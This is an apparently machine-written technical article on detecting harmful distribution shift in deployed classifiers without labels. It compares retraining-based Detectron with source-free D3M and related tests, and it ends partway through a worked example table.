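# Source-free and retraining-based monitoring of deployed models: privacy, storage and contamination risks

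## Monitoring a deployed model without labels

Monitoring a machine-learning model means checking whether it still works as well after deployment as it did in its developers' tests. Models learn from past examples, and later cases can differ from these in ways that raise the error rate. When the correct answers, called labels, become available soon after the predictions, monitoring mostly means counting mistakes. But labels often arrive late or never.

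In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) describe, for example, a model for the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals, which they built and tested on the records of 143,049 patients. Every 24 hours, it uses 91 items from a patient's record, such as laboratory results and blood transfusions, to predict whether the patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. The outcome for a prediction made on 1 March may therefore not be known until 15 March.

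Besides arriving late, outcomes are skewed towards deaths at first, because a death on the third day is recorded that day, while 14-day survival can't be recorded until the fourteenth. Deaths are also rare. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar dataset from seven hospitals, in which about 4% of patients die within 14 days. At that rate, a group of 50 patients contains about two deaths on average, and a model that predicts survival for everybody is about 96% accurate. Finally, if doctors act on a high risk score and the patient lives, the prediction looks wrong in the record.

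The base model is the deployed model being monitored. Its source data are the labelled examples its developers used to train it, and the held-out set is data from the same origin that they kept out of training. After deployment, inputs arrive without labels, and a monitor tests them in groups of size $m$, called deployment batches.

### Shifts that hurt and shifts that do not

$P$ denotes the distribution of the source data, and $Q$ denotes the distribution of the data after deployment. Each combines the frequency of inputs $x$, written $P(x)$ for the source data, with the probability of each label $y$ given $x$, written $P(y\mid x)$. For example, patients with a given set of readings might die 8% of the time. Distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$.

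In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, if a hospital starts to admit more people from nursing homes, its patients are older, but a patient with given readings has the same risk as before. In concept shift, that relationship changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a COVID-19 mortality model trained only on patients who fell ill before vaccination. After the vaccine spread, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk of death. If vaccination status is not among the model's inputs, the same readings now go with a lower risk. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds of shift data drift and concept drift.

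To decide whether to worry about a shift, a hospital needs to know whether it is deteriorating, which neither label shows. A shift is deteriorating if the base model $f$ makes more errors than before, $\mathrm{err}_Q(f) > \mathrm{err}_P(f)$, and non-deteriorating otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues have a clear example of each in their mortality data. They trained a model on patients from before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year through 2021. The model's performance hardly changed, although the patients changed somewhat. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.82% died, and tested it on mixtures with more and more patients over 85, of whom 7.82% died. This model's performance fell clearly.

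It is hard to predict which changes will hurt a model's performance. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when two of the Toronto hospitals upgraded their troponin test (a blood test for heart damage) to a more sensitive version in 2015. They did detect shifts at another hospital when staff changed how often they ran two other blood tests. Predictive performance also fell there for several groups of patients, including those with respiratory disease.

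Without labels, the common practice is to watch the inputs for any shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of degradation in medical systems, finds that most research still stops at detection. Such a monitor goes off as readily for the harmless half-year shifts as for the harmful age-group shifts, so people learn to ignore it.

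### A monitor as a hypothesis test

A monitor has to detect from a batch of unlabelled inputs whether something is wrong with the base model, usually with a statistical hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong. The monitor computes a single statistic $\tilde\phi$ from the batch, which should be larger when something is wrong.

On its own the number means little. Is 0.12 high? To find out, the developers compute the same statistic beforehand on many batches of size $m$ from the held-out set, where they know that nothing has shifted. The results form the reference distribution, $\Phi$. Suppose they use 1,000 reference batches and a significance level of $\alpha = 0.10$, which are the figures Nguyen and colleagues choose for their main experiments. The threshold is then the value that only the top 100 reference results reach, and the rule for an alarm is

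$$\tilde\phi \ge \mathrm{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}(\Phi).$$

If the data have not shifted, a new batch is another draw from the same pool, and it crosses the threshold about 10% of the time. This is the false positive rate, the frequency of alarms when nothing is wrong, and $\alpha$ sets it directly. A hospital that tests one batch a week at this level should expect about five false alarms a year from a model that is working properly. The true positive rate is the frequency of alarms when the model has got worse. It can't be set directly. It depends on the statistic, on how much worse the model has got and on the batch size $m$, because small batches give noisy values. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces false alarms but increases missed failures.

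The reference distribution covers only unshifted data, so the construction does not hold the alarm rate at $\alpha$ under a non-deteriorating shift, even though nothing is wrong with the model there either. Suppose the statistic is the average age of the patients in a batch. With a valid reference distribution and a correct 10% threshold, this monitor keeps its promised false positive rate on unshifted data. But it will raise an alarm every week once the hospital takes in older patients, even if the model predicts their deaths just as well. A useful monitor therefore needs a statistic that moves with the model's errors and not merely with the inputs.

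### Disagreement as a warning sign

One candidate is the disagreement rate. Take another classifier $h$ and count how often it predicts differently from the base model on the batch:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)\neq f(x_i)\}.$$

Disagreement between models that fit the source data about equally well can indicate errors without labels. For example, if every patient in the source data is plotted by age and blood pressure, the base model can be pictured as a line that separates predicted deaths from predicted survivals. Many other lines would separate the same patients about equally well. Where the patients are densely clustered, these lines nearly coincide, because a line that deviated there would misclassify training patients. Beyond the range of the source data, the lines spread apart. If new patients fall where equally good lines give different predictions, the training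 data did not determine the answer for those patients, and the base model's prediction is in effect a guess.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, argue by contradiction that if classifiers that generalise to the same region behave inconsistently on a new batch, the batch cannot lie inside that region. Their monitor, Detectron, trains new classifiers of this kind for each batch. Nguyen and colleagues' monitor, D3M, instead samples alternative predictions from a distribution learned before deployment.

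Disagreement does not prove that the base model is wrong. The base model may be right about the new patients and the dissenting classifiers wrong, in which case the alarm is false. All of them may also make the same mistake on the new patients and agree perfectly. The choice of classifiers matters too. Nguyen and colleagues show theoretically that a very flexible family of classifiers can find some way to disagree under most shifts, while a simple family, such as linear classifiers, is often not flexible enough to do so.

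### What unlabelled data cannot settle

A better statistic would not fix these defects. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every method of this kind. The proof assumes complete knowledge of the source distribution, including labels, and of how often each input occurs after deployment, which is far more than any real monitor has. Even so, without further assumptions, this information determines the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if it determines the new labelling rule $Q(y\mid x)$. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data, and no single method can do it under every kind of shift.

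The original illustration uses two overlapping bell curves, but a simpler example with invented figures shows the same thing. Of 1,000 source patients, 100 died, and 80 of those had a high reading on a blood test. Of the 900 survivors, 180 had a high reading. The model predicts death whenever the reading is high, so it is wrong about 20 deaths and 180 survivors, an error rate of 20%. After deployment, 500 of the next 1,000 patients have a high reading, and nobody knows yet who will die.

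The change may be covariate shift, with a high reading carrying the same risk of death as before (80 deaths in 260, or 31%). In that case, about 346 of the 500 patients with high readings survive, and the model is wrong about all of them. It also misses about 14 deaths among the other patients, so its error rate is 36%. Alternatively, the hospital may now receive sicker patients, half of whom will die, while high readings remain as common as before both among patients who die and among those who survive. This is called label shift. The model is then wrong about 100 deaths and 100 survivors, so its error rate is still 20%.

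Both stories fit the unlabelled data to the last patient. In one the shift is deteriorating and in the other it is not, and a monitor that works from the inputs has to give the same verdict in both. So every label-free monitor rests on some assumption about how the world changes, whether or not its designers spell it out. (Garg and colleagues go on to propose a practical method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, and they say plainly that it too must fail under some shifts.)

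Detectron and D3M both assume that the true labelling rule is the same before and after deployment. Ginsberg and colleagues consider only covariate shift. Nguyen and colleagues prove that disagreement tracks deterioration if the rule is unchanged, the shift in the inputs is bounded and the gap in disagreement is large enough. The vaccination case violates the assumption of an unchanged rule. If patients arrive with the same readings as before but die less often, no statistic of the inputs changes. There may be other good reasons for a monitor to keep training data, but doing so does not overcome this limit, which Garg and colleagues show holds even when the method knows the source distribution perfectly.

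### Two questions that sort the methods

A monitor's privacy, storage and contamination risks depend on whether it reads source data during deployment and whether it makes gradient updates, and all four combinations are possible. A gradient update is a training step that changes a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. A retraining-based monitor makes gradient updates, usually with access to source data. A source-free monitor reads no source data, and it is also forward-only if it makes no gradient updates and only runs inputs through a model to get outputs (a forward pass).

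| | Makes gradient updates | Makes no gradient updates |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads source data** | Detectron, by Ginsberg and colleagues | A permutation test on old and new samples, as run by Nguyen and colleagues |
| **Reads no source data** | Tent, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) (an adaptation method, not a monitor) | D3M, by Nguyen and colleagues |

The permutation test is the simplest of these methods. In one version, Nguyen and colleagues fit one bell curve to stored source samples and another to the new batch, then measure the distance between the curves. They then pool and shuffle the samples and repeat the measurement to see how large a distance chance alone produces. The test needs no gradients, but it cannot run without the stored samples.

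Tent, by Wang and colleagues, is a test-time adaptation method, meaning that it changes a deployed model's parameters using the unlabelled inputs the model receives. It tries to repair the model immediately, whereas a monitor raises an alarm and leaves the decision to people. Tent lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model assigns to class $c$. Entropy is low when the model is confident, so each update pushes the model towards confidence on the current batch. The updates change only the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers, which make up under 1% of the parameters. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs, Tent reduced the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a method that only re-estimates the normalisation statistics. However, when a model trained on handwritten digits was applied to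 photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Wang and colleagues give privacy as one reason a model might be distributed without its source data. This source-free approach protects the people in the training set, but not the people whose inputs arrive later. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* that after adaptation the parameters depend on all past inputs.

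A method that makes "no gradient updates" can still learn from deployment data. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists adaptation methods that change anything from prompts to the full set of parameters, and some methods do this without gradients in the usual sense. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes one that changes a model's core weights with two forward passes per update, without the backward pass used in ordinary training. D3M, by contrast, keeps its parameters fixed after deployment.

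In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues compared Detectron and D3M, which are in opposite corners of the table. They argue that D3M is less exposed to "accidental data contamination or privacy leakage" because it needs neither the training data nor any retraining. They add that it avoids storing sensitive samples and fine-tuning that could destabilise a system in production. They base these arguments on the monitors' design. Their experiments measure true and false positive rates, but don't test what either monitor leaks under attack or how it fails when given corrupted data.

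Such gaps are common in this field. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. They found no formal evaluation in 45 of them, and an evaluation in live production in only nine. There are solid tests of what D3M detects, but none of the safety claim, which also conflates whether a monitor reads source data with whether it trains anything. The argument about storage depends on the first property, the argument about destabilising updates on the second, and the argument about privacy on both.

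## A monitor that retrains: the constrained-disagreement test

To test a deployment batch, Detectron trains new classifiers that still do well on the source data but disagree with the base model on as many of the new inputs as possible. It does the same beforehand with unshifted inputs, and it raises an alarm if disagreement is unusually easy to achieve on the new batch.

### Origins in PQ learning

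The procedure comes from research on classifiers that may decline to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, consider a learner that trains on labelled examples from $P$ and then faces unlabelled inputs from any distribution $Q$, including one that an adversary chooses. A classifier that must always answer can't guarantee a low error rate, because an adversary who finds a single mistake can keep repeating that input. So they let the classifier reject inputs, but limit how often it can reject data from $P$, which rules out a classifier that rejects everything. They set no such limit on $Q$, because rejecting all the new inputs is correct if they are strange enough.

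They call this PQ learning. A learner achieves it for a family of classifiers, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if for any $P$, any $Q$ and any true labelling rule in the family,

$$\mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{err}_Q \le \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mathrm{rej}_P$ is the share of inputs from $P$ that the classifier rejects, and $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is the share of inputs from $Q$ that it accepts and gets wrong.

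Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled new inputs. It first trains an ordinary classifier $h$. Then it searches the family for the classifier $c$ with the highest score

$$s(c) = \mathrm{dis}_{\text{new}}(h,c) - (n+1)\,\mathrm{dis}_{\text{train}}(h,c),$$

where each $\mathrm{dis}$ is the share of inputs on which $h$ and $c$ differ. A single disagreement on the training data costs $(n+1)/n$, which is more than $c$ could gain by disagreeing on every new input. The winner therefore agrees with $h$ on all the training data. Rejectron rejects every input on which the two differ, repeats the search on the new inputs that remain, and stops when the best score is $\varepsilon$ or less. Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there can be at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

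This controls errors if the true labelling rule belongs to the family and the labels contain no noise. In that case, both $h$ and the true rule fit the training data perfectly. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, the true rule would agree with $h$ on the training data and contradict it on more than $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs. The search would have found the true rule, or a classifier scoring at least as well, and would not have stopped. The true rule doesn't have to be known, as long as the search covers it.

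The guarantee needs a great deal of data, though. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron rejects at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from $P$ and errs on at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of those from $Q$, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. Linear classifiers that read nine measurements per patient have $d = 10$. With 10,000 labelled patients, 10,000 new ones and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem allows errors on up to 57% of the new patients, which is useless. With a million of each, the figure is 6.8%. A hospital with a batch of 50 gets nothing from this theorem, and Ginsberg and colleagues accordingly keep the search for a dissenting classifier but put a statistical test in place of the guarantee.

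They also had to overcome practical obstacles. Rejectron handles only two classes and has no protection against overfitting (memorising individual examples instead of learning a general pattern). It also weights training examples heavily by repeating each one $n+1$ times. One of their test cases is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals in which the task is to spot metastatic cancer. Repeating its 302,436 training images this way would produce more than 91 billion rows.

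### Training a classifier to disagree

Detectron uses what Ginsberg and colleagues call constrained disagreement classifiers. Each is a working copy, a temporary classifier trained only for the test. It must be the same kind of model as the base model, be trained on the source data with the same algorithm, and perform about as well on unseen data from the source distribution. Within those limits, it should disagree with the base model on as much of the batch as possible. When the base model is a neural network, each working copy starts from the base model's weights, which shortens training.

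With two classes, training a classifier to disagree just means giving it the opposite label. With ten classes there are nine ways to disagree, and it is less obvious what to aim for. Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. One could try to raise this quantity instead, with the base model's prediction as the target. But it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so training could go on gaining from one photograph for ever. Ginsberg and colleagues instead lower a disagreement loss,

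$$\tilde\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\log \hat y_c,$$

where $N$ is the number of classes, $f(x)$ is the base model's prediction and $\hat y_c$ is the probability that the working copy gives to class $c$.

Suppose there are ten classes and the base model labels a photograph "cat". At first the working copy agrees, with a probability of 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each other class. Its loss is $-\log 0.01 = 4.61$. If training moves it to 0 for cat and $1/9$ for each other class, the loss falls to $\log 9 = 2.20$, the lowest possible value. A copy that still ranks cat first can't get below $\log 10 = 2.30$, so it has to disagree with the base model to reach the minimum. However, a copy that switches confidently to "dog", with 0.91 for dog and 0.01 for each other class, including cat, has a loss of 4.10, only slightly lower than at the start. Minimizing the loss therefore spreads the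 copy's probability evenly across the nine other classes instead of concentrating it on one.

The full training objective combines this with ordinary training on the $n$ source examples:

$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{n+m}\left(\sum_{\text{source}} \ell(g(x), y) + \lambda\sum_{\text{batch}}\tilde\ell(x)\right).$$

Here $g$ is the working copy, $\ell$ is the ordinary cross-entropy and $y$ is the true label. Detectron therefore needs the source labels as well as the source inputs.

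The weight $\lambda = 1/(m+1)$ makes agreement on one source example count more than disagreement on all $m$ new inputs. Each agreement on a source example counts as 1, and each disagreement on a new input counts as $\lambda$. For a batch of $m = 50$, $\lambda$ is $1/51$, so disagreeing on all 50 new inputs counts as $50/51$, or about 0.98, which is less than one agreement on source data. Rejectron gets the same ordering by repeating the source examples, whereas Detectron down-weights the new inputs and needs no extra rows. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the weight needed no tuning.

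The ordering is only approximate, because training minimizes logarithmic losses rather than counts. Lowering the loss on each of the 50 inputs from 4.61 to 2.20 reduces the weighted sum by 2.36. Letting the probability of the correct class fall from 0.90 to about 0.085 on one source example would raise the sum by the same amount, so the whole batch still counts for roughly as much as one source example. Neural networks train on small groups of examples called training batches, and Ginsberg and colleagues advise including the whole deployment batch in every training batch when the deployment batch is small. The same 50 inputs then count many times in each pass through the source data, so the weight has to be divided by the number of times they are repeated.

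### Five attempts per batch

One working copy may not find every weak spot, so Detectron trains up to five in sequence. After each copy, it removes the inputs on which that copy disagreed with the base model, and the next copy works only on the remaining inputs. In an invented example with 50 inputs, if the copies disagree on 12, 6, 3, 1 and 1 of them, the final disagreement rate is 23 out of 50, or 0.46.

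Ginsberg and colleagues tested whether these disagreements are related to errors, as a monitor of errors requires. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection made to resemble it. Their base model is right on 87% of the photographs in the first and 77% in the second. They trained sequences of ten working copies on batches of 50, with 100 repetitions. The copies disagreed more on CIFAR-10.1 and kept their accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. As the sequence grew, accuracy rose on the photographs that no copy had yet disputed, so the disputed photographs were disproportionately ones that the base model got wrong.

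A variant of the test uses entropy instead of counting disagreements. It averages the probabilities from the base model and all its working copies, computes the entropy of that average for each input, and compares these entropies with those from unshifted inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend this variant because it detects more shifts, but the disagreement rate is easier to interpret.

### Calibration and the verdict

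Detectron measures the copies' disagreement on the same inputs they were trained on, so a rate of 0.46 is not by itself evidence of shift. With enough training, a flexible network can learn to disagree on almost any inputs, including unshifted ones.

Ginsberg and colleagues considered a cleaner design, which trains on half the batch and measures disagreement on the other half. They prove that this version can detect covariate shift, because if nothing has changed, the new inputs are no more likely than fresh source inputs to produce the higher disagreement count. But a batch of ten would leave only five inputs for the measurement. They wanted a test that works on very small batches, so they use every input for both training and measurement, which means they have to calibrate the test.

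The calibration has 100 rounds. In each, Detectron draws $m$ inputs at random from the held-out set, treats them as a deployment batch, trains up to five working copies to disagree on them and records the final rate. The 100 rates form the reference distribution. Detectron then runs the same procedure on each deployment batch and raises an alarm if the batch's rate is above the 95th percentile of that distribution, for a nominal false positive rate of 5%. With only 100 rounds, the true false positive rate can fall anywhere from about 2% to 10% by chance.

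Calibration and testing have to use the same settings, including the batch size, learning rate, number of copies and stopping rule. A hospital that switches from testing 50 patients at a time to 100, or replaces its base model, has to calibrate again.

With the default settings, the test trains at most 500 classifiers for calibration and at most five more for each deployment batch. A hospital that tests weekly would therefore train up to 260 a year after calibration. Calibration needs no deployment data, so the developers can finish it before launch, on their own machines. The later training uses each deployment batch, so it can't be done before launch.

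### Why every test trains on source data again

Detectron keeps only a threshold from calibration. The classifiers trained during calibration can't be reused for a later batch, because they learned to disagree with the base model on other inputs. Detectron tests whether a classifier can fit the source data and still contradict the base model on this week's patients by trying to train one.

The attempt is informative only because of the source data. Without the source term in the loss, a working copy could satisfy the disagreement term by reversing every prediction. It would then disagree on 100% of both new and unshifted inputs, so comparing the two could not reveal a shift. Nguyen and colleagues give this as the reason Detectron still needs training data after deployment. They see this requirement as a limit on scale, since a small device at the point of use may not have room for a large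 training set.

After each pass through the source data, Detectron checks the working copy on labelled validation data, which are source-like examples that the copy did not train on. It stops training if the copy's performance has fallen by more than 5% from the base model's, or after ten passes. For a base model with 87% accuracy, the limit is about 82%. If the batch is unshifted, no general pattern separates it from the source data, so the copy can disagree with the base model only by memorising individual inputs. This damages its predictions for similar inputs elsewhere, which lowers the validation score. Under a harmful shift, the copy can learn to treat the new inputs differently as a group without damaging its other predictions.

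These passes can require a lot of computation. On Camelyon17, Ginsberg and colleagues used a random sample of 50,000 source images per pass instead of all 302,436. Even so, in the worst case, five copies with ten passes each would process 2.5 million source images to test a batch of as few as ten.

### How little training is enough

Detectron may need far less than that. In a runtime experiment with batches of 100 photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, Ginsberg and colleagues gave each working copy a single training batch of the 100 photographs under test and 412 random source images. They removed the disputed photographs after each step and trained for up to 150 steps, stopping early if ten steps in a row produced no new disagreement.

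Ten training batches, about 4,100 source images in total, were enough to separate shifted from unshifted photographs almost perfectly. The average gap between the two disagreement rates grew until about 50 batches and then shrank, because the copies were learning to disagree with the deployed model on every image. Once both rates reach 100%, the gap is zero, however large the shift.

An operator therefore has to fix the amount of training in advance, and can use calibration to choose it. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the disagreement rate on unshifted inputs is about 0.5, which leaves room for a higher rate on shifted ones. The right stopping point depends on the dataset and the model. Their experiment covers one pair of image collections that differ in a known way, so the figure of ten training batches would need checking before it is used for hospital records.

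### What remains after a test

After the algorithm returns a yes or a no, the operator can delete the working copies and the mixed set of source and deployment data used to train them. The published algorithm has no deletion step, so the operator's software has to handle it. The operator has to keep the threshold, the source data and the validation data for the next batch, but can delete the held-out calibration inputs unless they expect to calibrate again.

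Detectron leaves the base model that serves patients unchanged, so the term "retraining-based" can mislead. It starts the working copies from the base model's weights and trains only those copies to disagree with the base model's predictions. Each test starts from the original base model rather than from copies used in an earlier test, so a bad batch does not carry over into the next test.

### Which models it can monitor

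Detectron's practical advantage is that it works on any type of classifier already in use, even if the developers did not plan for monitoring when they trained it. D3M, by contrast, needs a model with a feature extractor that gradient descent can train.

This matters a lot for hospital data, which usually come as tables. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, often do better on tables than neural networks. The disagreement loss does not apply directly to boosted trees, so Ginsberg and colleagues get the same effect by changing the data. With $N$ classes, they enter each new input $N-1$ times, once with each label other than the base model's prediction, and give each entry a weight of $1/(N-1)$. With ten classes, a photograph that the base model labels "cat" becomes nine entries, with labels such as "dog" and "truck" and a weight of $1/9$ each. With two classes,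 it becomes a single entry with the opposite label. For models that learn by cross-entropy, this is mathematically identical to the disagreement loss.

The heart-disease experiment used a dataset with nine measurements per patient and 358 training patients. The boosted-tree base model took less than five seconds to train. At that speed, training all 500 calibration classifiers would take about 40 minutes and checking a deployment batch less than half a minute, so training time is little obstacle for a small table.

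Because the copies are the same type of model as the deployed one, they may be unable to disagree with it on shifted data if that type is too simple. In a toy example by Ginsberg and colleagues, a curved line separates the two true classes. Detectron misses the shift when the copies can draw only straight lines. With simple curves, it catches a distant shift but misses a near one, and with more flexible curves, it catches both. A hospital that runs a simple linear risk score may therefore get a weak monitor, although a model too simple for its task often does poorly in ordinary tests and may never be deployed.

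### Other monitors that train at test time

Several other tests train something new for each batch. The simplest is the domain classifier, which *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses in detail. The test labels source inputs 0 and new inputs 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has shifted, the accuracy should be near 50%. The test requires only the inputs, not diagnoses or outcomes.

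The drawback is that training and testing have to share the data. With ten new patients and ten old ones, split in half, the classifier is trained on ten people and tested on the other ten. It must classify at least nine correctly to show a shift at the 5% level, because guessing gets eight or more right 5.5% of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves less for testing. The test also doesn't use the base model, so it can't tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

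The deep-kernel test in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the classifier with a learned kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. If two samples come from the same distribution, a source input should on average be as similar to a new input as to another source input. A neural network turns each input into features, which the kernel compares. Liu and colleagues train the network on part of both samples to maximise the gap in similarity relative to its noise. They then measure the gap on the remaining data and use a permutation test to compare it with the gaps in shuffled data. They also show that measuring a domain classifier's accuracy is equivalent to using one particular, rather crude kernel.

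This test also needs unlabeled source inputs, along with many new inputs. To tell CIFAR-10.1 from CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 images from each and tested on 1,031 more, and the test still detected the difference in only 74% of runs. They used separate images for training and testing because reusing the same ones would require retraining the kernel for every shuffle. Detectron does similar repeated training in its 100 calibration rounds, which lets it use every input in a small batch for both training and testing.

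A closer relative of Detectron produces an estimate of the damage instead of an alarm. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a critic: a linear classifier that takes the base model's internal features, or its output scores, as inputs. They train it to agree with the base model on source data and to disagree on the new data. The disagreement discrepancy between the base model $f$ and a critic $h$ is

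$$\Delta(f,h) = \mathrm{dis}_Q(f,h) - \mathrm{dis}_P(f,h).$$

If $h$ were the true labelling rule, each disagreement would be an error, and $\Delta$ would be exactly the rise in the base model's error rate. The true rule is unknown, but nobody designed it to make the base model look bad, whereas training designs the critic to do just that. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's. On that assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

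$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_P(f) + \hat\Delta(f,h) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P n_Q}},$$

where the hats mark values that they measure on $n_P$ source examples and $n_Q$ new inputs, both kept out of the critic's training. The source examples need labels for the base model's error rate, while the critic itself learns from the base model's predictions.

The square-root term raises the bound when samples are small. With 10,000 source examples, 50 new inputs and $\delta = 0.01$, it adds 22 percentage points. With 5,000 new inputs, it adds under four. So the method suits a large backlog of unlabelled cases better than a weekly batch. Across 11 image datasets, the bound based on output scores held in 98.9% of cases when the base model was trained with ordinary methods. It held in only 75% when the base model was trained to produce features that hide the differences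 between source and new data, because a critic that reads only those features can't find the disagreements.

Rosenfeld and Garg also designed a disagreement loss, $\log_2(1+e^{s-\bar s})$, where $s$ is the critic's score for the base model's class and $\bar s$ is its average score for the other classes. In the cat photograph example, the confident switch from cat to dog lowers this loss from 6.5 to 0.7 but barely lowers Detectron's. In their experiments, it produced more disagreement than two older losses, but they did not compare it with Detectron's.

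## A source-free monitor: training, calibration and deployment

Detectron trains dissenting classifiers each time a batch arrives, whereas D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) does all its learning before deployment. The developers train the base model to output a spread of possible predictions for each input. The monitor later draws alternative predictions from that spread without further training or source data. Nguyen and colleagues divide the procedure into three stages: training, calibration and deployment.

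### Training: a last layer with uncertain weights

A neural network classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns an input, such as a patient's record, into a list of numbers $\psi$, called its features. The last layer multiplies these by a table of weights to get one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(z)_y = e^{z_y}/\sum_c e^{z_c}$.

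D3M uses a special last layer. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, introduced it as a cheap way to make a network's uncertainty estimates better. An ordinary last layer stores one value for each weight. A variational Bayesian last layer stores a bell curve for the weights of each class $k$, with mean $\bar w_k$ and covariance $S_k$. The uncertainty about the weights carries over to the logits, so an input with features $\psi$ has

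$$z_k \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\bar w_k^\top\psi,\; \psi^\top S_k\,\psi\right).$$

In an invented example, a class has two features, with mean weights of 1 and −0.5 and weight variances of 0.04 and 0.25. A patient with features (2, 0) gets a logit of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A patient with features (2, 3) gets a logit of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.55. The second weight is uncertain, perhaps because few source patients had a large second feature, and this uncertainty substantially increases the standard deviation only for patients who do. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty estimates, describes the layer as essentially a Bayesian logistic regression on learned features.

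The feature extractor has no such uncertainty. If it maps an unusual input to ordinary features, the spread of the logits is also ordinary and doesn't show that the input was unusual.

The base model's prediction averages over the spread. Writing $q(\cdot\mid x)$ for the distribution of the logits, the probability of class $y$ is

$$\mathbb P(y\mid x) = \mathbb E_{z\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\mathrm{softmax}(z)_y\right],$$

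and the model predicts the class $\bar y$ with the highest value. The developers train the extractor and the last layer together on the labelled source data, by maximising

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \mathrm{softmax}(z)_y\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right].$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct label. On its own it would remove all the spread, because the log-softmax function is concave, so its average over a spread of logits is never higher than its value at their mean. The second term prevents this by using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from a fixed reference distribution $p$, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single logit with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence equals $\tfrac12(\sigma^2+\mu^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$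 approaches zero.

Nguyen and colleagues write this penalty as acting on the logits. *Flexible Bayesian Last Layer Models Using Implicit Priors and Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2024) writes it as acting on the weights, though in the objective for the version of the layer that predicts numbers instead of classes. D3M uses the code by Harrison and colleagues, so the penalty probably acts on the weights in practice. Either way, without the penalty the monitor would have nothing to sample.

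### Calibration: the largest of 5,000 disagreements

Calibration uses the inputs of the held-out set but not their labels. In each of $T$ rounds, D3M draws $m$ inputs at random with replacement, so the same patient can appear twice in a batch. One forward pass gives the distribution of logits for every input in the batch. D3M works out the base prediction $\bar y_i$ for each input $i$, then makes $K$ draws of alternative predictions. In draw $k$, it samples

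$$z_i^{(k)}\sim q(\cdot\mid x_i),\qquad p_i^{(k)}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_i^{(k)}}{\tau}\right),\qquad \hat y_i^{(k)}\sim\mathrm{Categorical}\!\left(p_i^{(k)}\right).$$

In words, it samples logits, divides them by a temperature $\tau$, converts them to probabilities and picks a label at random with those probabilities. The result of round $t$ is the highest disagreement rate among the $K$ draws:

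$$\phi_t=\max_{k\le K}\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf 1\{\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\}.$$

Here is an invented case with five patients and three draws:

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eve | Disagreement rate |
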